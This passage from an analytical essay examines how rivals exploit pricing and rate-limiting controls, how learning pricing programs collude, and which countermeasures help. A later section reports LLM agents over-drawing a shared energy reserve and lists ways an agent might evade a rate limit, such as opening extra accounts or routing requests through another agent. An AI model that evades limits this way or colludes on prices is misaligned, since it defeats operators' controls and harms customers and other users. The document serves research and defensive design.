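A step limit makes a controller's next moves predictable. If a seller's costs rise and its program has to raise a price from $100 to $150 by at most $10 a day, customers may guess after the second increase that more are coming and buy early. A trading program that buys 10,000 shares in orders of 100 is predictable in the same way. Another trader who recognises the pattern can buy 1,000 shares at $50 and sell them at $50.10 once the program's purchases have raised the price. The trader's $100 profit comes from the program's owner or others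 who buy at the higher price.

Rules that respond only to current prices are predictable even without a step limit. In the model of *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), a seller can learn a rival's entire rule in at most K price changes, where K is the number of possible prices. The seller can then choose opening prices that steer both programs towards the sequence it prefers. With 20 possible prices, learning the rule takes up to 20 minutes if the rival's program responds every minute, and up to 20 days if it has a 24-hour cooldown. These trial prices are free in the model, but a real seller would lose some money on them.

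The cooldown has its own weakness, because a counterpart can use it to predict when no reply can come. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) quotes advice from Repricer.com, a pricing software company, telling sellers to schedule their most aggressive price changes for the hours when competitors are not adjusting theirs. This is marketing, so it doesn't prove that the tactic is profitable, but it does show that sellers can buy a tool for it.

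A fixed schedule leaves a program open to worse exploitation. If the program checks rival prices at noon each day, a rival can undercut it from 12:01 p.m. until 11:59 the next morning, then restore its normal price during the check. The program never detects the undercut, so it never responds.

### Pricing programs with different speeds

Unequal cooldowns can affect prices even if nobody is trying to exploit them. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) summarises a study by Brown and MacKay, who examined hourly prices of allergy drugs at five US online retailers in 2018 and 2019. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some far more often than others. The faster retailers reacted quickly to the slower ones and were consistently cheaper. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices are nonetheless higher than if all firms set them at the same time.

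A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price in dollars and r is the rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4. Now suppose one can change its price only once a week while the other responds within minutes. The slow seller knows that the fast one will match a quarter of any price cut, so it has less to gain from cutting.

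| | Price of the slow seller | Price of the fast seller | Profit of the slow seller | Profit of the fast seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices together | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| One is slow, one is fast | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |

Both sellers earn more and customers pay higher prices, so neither seller has a reason to complain about the slow one's cooldown. The data from the five retailers fit this account, but they can't prove that speed caused the price differences. A retailer that charges less for other reasons may also have invested in faster software.

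Owners may even choose slow controllers. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose pricing programs learn by moving steadily towards whatever earns more at the moment. Each program starts out very likely to charge a high price and always ends up charging a low one. The firms choose only how fast their programs learn, and they care about the profits earned during the learning.

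In one numerical example, each firm earns 8 when both prices are high and −1 when both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so a program learns to charge the low price faster once its rival's price has dropped. A firm that speeds up its own program also speeds up its rival's, which ends the profitable period sooner. If both programs start with a 90% probability of a high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best learning rate is about 0.91.

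The incentive reverses if a firm gains at least as much by undercutting a high-price rival as by matching a low-price one. If the undercutting firm earned 11 instead of 9, for example, each firm would always prefer to learn faster, and no finite speed would be an equilibrium. Firms therefore limit their learning speed in some markets but not in others, depending on how these payoffs compare, which an outsider may find hard to measure. Where firms do limit it, prices stay above the competitive level for longer, so the calmer market benefits the firms but not their customers.

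### Learning programs with random timing

Conjeaud and colleagues tested how timing affects programs that learn by trial and error. Two simulated sellers each used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how profitable each price is, usually picks the best one and occasionally tries another at random. The sellers updated their prices at random moments, and whenever one did, the other also updated with probability q. They always moved together at q = 1 and moved independently at q = 0. The researchers scored the results from 0 for competitive prices to 1 for monopoly prices.

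The effect of independent timing depended on how much the programs knew about each other:

| What each program could see | Result with independent timing |
|---|---|
| Only its own profits | Prices close to the competitive level |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | Little collusion; hardly any learned punishments for price cuts |
| The rival's current price | Strong collusion, with learned punishments for price cuts |

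Pricing programs that track only their own profits can coordinate by accident. When both charge low prices, both learn that low prices earn little, and if they update at the same time, they switch to high prices together. High prices are then profitable for both until one tries a lower price. If they update at independent times, the first program to raise its price faces a rival still charging a low price, so it learns that high prices are unprofitable. Random timing breaks up this accidental coordination much as it breaks up clusters of routers.

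The researchers also had two programs, each choosing between a high and a low price, learn for 100,000 updates with simultaneous timing and then continue with independent timing. Before the change, the programs repeatedly returned to high prices. Afterwards they failed to do so and eventually charged low prices most of the time. Random timing thus kept its damping effect while the programs continued to learn, as a damping tool must, but the published result is one representative run of a very simple market.

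Random timing kept working after the programs learned in the switching test, but it failed against programs that could see a rival's current price. Those programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to high prices together, which works even if the answer comes at an unpredictable moment. The two cases differ in more than information, because the programs in the switching test had two prices and kept experimenting at a constant rate, while those that saw the current price had 15 and gradually stopped experimenting. A fairer comparison is with programs that saw the rival's average price, which had the same settings as those that saw its current price but colluded little when their timing was independent.

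Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues write that most academic studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion under FuelWatch. A German scheme that publishes fuel prices without synchronising them had the opposite effect. The comparison fits the simulations, but the two countries' fuel markets differ in other ways. FuelWatch also combines a daily cooldown, simultaneous changes and published prices, so it is hard to tell which of these raised prices.

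Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two sellers that used a more advanced method and could set any price instead of choosing from a list. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 price changes. In 36% of the simulations, the punishments they had learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Making 50,000 changes takes about 14 hours at one per second, 35 days at one per minute, and 137 years at one per day. A cap on the frequency of price changes therefore also limits how fast a counterpart can learn from the live market, but not what it learns in a simulator before its owner deploys it.

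These experiments vary timing and information. Conjeaud and colleagues' programs also had a fixed price range with a ceiling just above the monopoly price, but the researchers did not test a lower ceiling or limit the size of price changes. The timing experiments cannot establish whether a throttle, a step limit or a price limit still works after programs adapt to it. To find out, researchers would have to add one to a market of trained programs, let them train again and compare the results.

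### Language-model agents that share a resource

Agents based on large language models raise a related problem, since they can reason about a limit without thousands of trials. One attempt to study this, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), gives each of four agents the role of a household with surplus electricity by day and a shortage at night. They draw on a shared reserve that replenishes under moderate use and degrades if they withdraw more than it can renew. Each agent has instructions to keep its own electricity running, but none to protect the reserve. The researchers measure how far the reserve falls below its most productive level, how much emergency energy the agents need and how much capacity the reserve loses. The agents' withdrawals damaged the supply they depended on, a result the researchers call self-defeating over-appropriation.

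A small excess by one agent can deplete a shared reserve. Suppose a reserve holds up to 100 units and, when it contains x units, regains 0.4x(1 − x/100) a day. It renews fastest when half full, at 10 units a day, so four agents can take 2.5 each indefinitely at that level. If the reserve starts half full and three agents take 2.5 a day while the fourth takes 4.5, it shrinks, renews more slowly and can't meet the demand on day 14. A limit of 4.5 units per agent would not have prevented this. The limit has to apply to the total, or be low enough that the total is safe even when every agent takes its full allowance.

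*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents that do not respect a shared resource soon extract more from it than agents that do. It draws on older research on fisheries, pastures and similar commons, which found that users can sustain them with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. The three belong together because an unmonitored quota restrains only the agents that would have behaved well anyway.

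*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes experiments in which each agent repeatedly decides whether to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. The researchers could vary the mix of language models, the agents' ability to learn, whether they formed groups, and how scarce the resource was. When the resource was plentiful, overload fell to almost zero, although group formation made it slightly worse. In other conditions, as the title indicates, more sophisticated agents can produce worse collective outcomes. A test with spare capacity may therefore give a reassuring result that doesn't hold in a shortage, when damping matters most.

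These studies show that agents can overuse a resource, but not that a particular rate limit works. An agent that hits a limit might wait, open a second account or ask another agent to make the request. An experiment can measure how much of the limit's benefit remains only if it allows all of these responses.

### Replies to exploitation

An owner or operator can respond to these exploits in several ways, but no single reply works against all of them.

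| Exploit | Enforcement at the shared resource | Charge per attempt | Random thresholds or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate retries | Effective if clients can't fake identities | Effective if the charge exceeds the gain | Little effect |
| Duplicates against a random delay | Effective if all copies get the same delay | Effective if the charge exceeds the value of the time saved | No effect; the delay is already random |
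| Resting inside a dead band | Effective only if an operator can measure it | No effect | Smaller gain for the counterpart |
| Anticipating limited steps | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect; the direction remains visible |
| Moves during a cooldown | Effective if everyone must move together, with side effects | Little effect | Stops concealment, but not moves just after an update |

Enforcement at the shared resource removes the reward for greed, so it doesn't rely on clients to restrain themselves. Shenker argued in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that the outcome of selfish behaviour depends crucially on the rule a network switch uses to serve its users. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second. Nine clients send 10 each and a tenth client sends 110, for a total of 200. If the server discards half of the requests at random, the restrained clients get 5 answers a second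 each and the greedy one gets 55. If the server takes one request from each client in turn, all ten get 10, and the greedy client gains nothing from its extra 100 requests.

This depends on knowing who the clients are. If the greedy client opens nine more accounts, the server counts 19 clients and gives the owner of ten of them about 53 answers a second. CHOKe has the same weakness, because a sender that splits its traffic among ten flows is much less likely to cause a match. The opposite mistake leads to false suppression, since an office whose 500 employees share one Internet address may look like a single greedy client.

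Duplicate requests are easier to stop. A server can calculate the delay from the client's identity and the request's content, so all copies get the same delay. It can also attach copies to the attempt already in progress, as in Zhang and Wang's tests with retries.

Preventing sellers from exploiting each other's cooldowns can backfire. If a platform makes all sellers change their prices at the same moment, no seller can act while the others are unable to respond. But simultaneous updates also helped the learning programs collude. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms give pricing programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. This fits their results, but it would be hard to enforce where shoppers can see current prices, because a program can read the same web page.

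Charging for each attempt changes the payoffs directly. In the backoff game, any fee above 4 for an immediate retry makes backing off the better choice whatever the other client does. The second copy of a request saves the most time, so a fee that stops duplicates has to exceed the value of that saving. The second copy cuts the average wait from W/2 to W/3, a saving of W/6. If W is 10 seconds and a second is worth 1 cent to the client, the fee must be at least 1.7 cents. A fee of 0.6 cents would make nine copies more expensive than one but would still leave two copies worthwhile. The fee can also be charged in tokens, as in a retry budget. But any such charge also penalizes a client whose first attempt failed through no fault of its own, and it has no effect on a rival that rests inside a dead band, because resting takes no extra attempts.

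Random thresholds make the edge of a dead band harder to find. Suppose the bookseller's program draws a new threshold between 2% and 8% each day instead of using 5%. Assume the rival gains in proportion to its undercut on days when the program doesn't respond, and gains nothing when it does. With a fixed threshold, the rival can gain almost 5 points every day. With random ones, its best choice is a 4% undercut, which avoids a response on two days out of three and so gains 2.7 points a day on average. This holds even if the rival knows exactly how the program draws its thresholds. The drawback is that on some days the program responds to a difference of just over 2%, which may be noise. Random halt levels might likewise give traders less reason to rush to close their positions before the market reaches a known level, but they would also make it harder for honest investors to plan.

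Random timing gives a pricing program only limited protection. If the program checks rival prices at a random moment each day, a rival that undercuts it for half the day is caught half the time and can't avoid detection by restoring its price before a scheduled check. However, a rival that watches for each update and changes its price immediately afterwards still has, on average, a full interval before the next one. Only a faster response or a shorter interval reduces that advantage.

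Retests show whether any of these replies still works. ESMA suggests that trading firms retest after retraining their own programs, but a counterpart's owner has no duty to announce a redesign. The owner of a damping tool can instead look for signs of one, such as a growing share of near-identical requests, rival prices that cluster just inside the dead band, or price cuts that regularly follow the program's own updates within minutes. An operator could measure the remaining benefit by leaving the tool off on a few randomly chosen servers, comparing them with the rest, and repeating the comparison some months later. Damped and undamped clients need separate servers, because undamped clients on a shared server would slow down the damped ones and distort the result.

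Retesting a tool in simulation is safer than switching it off, but the simulation must run long enough for the simulated counterparts to learn. If they need 50,000 rounds to find a profitable response, as Frick's sellers sometimes did, a tool may pass a test that stops after 5,000 rounds and fail soon afterward.
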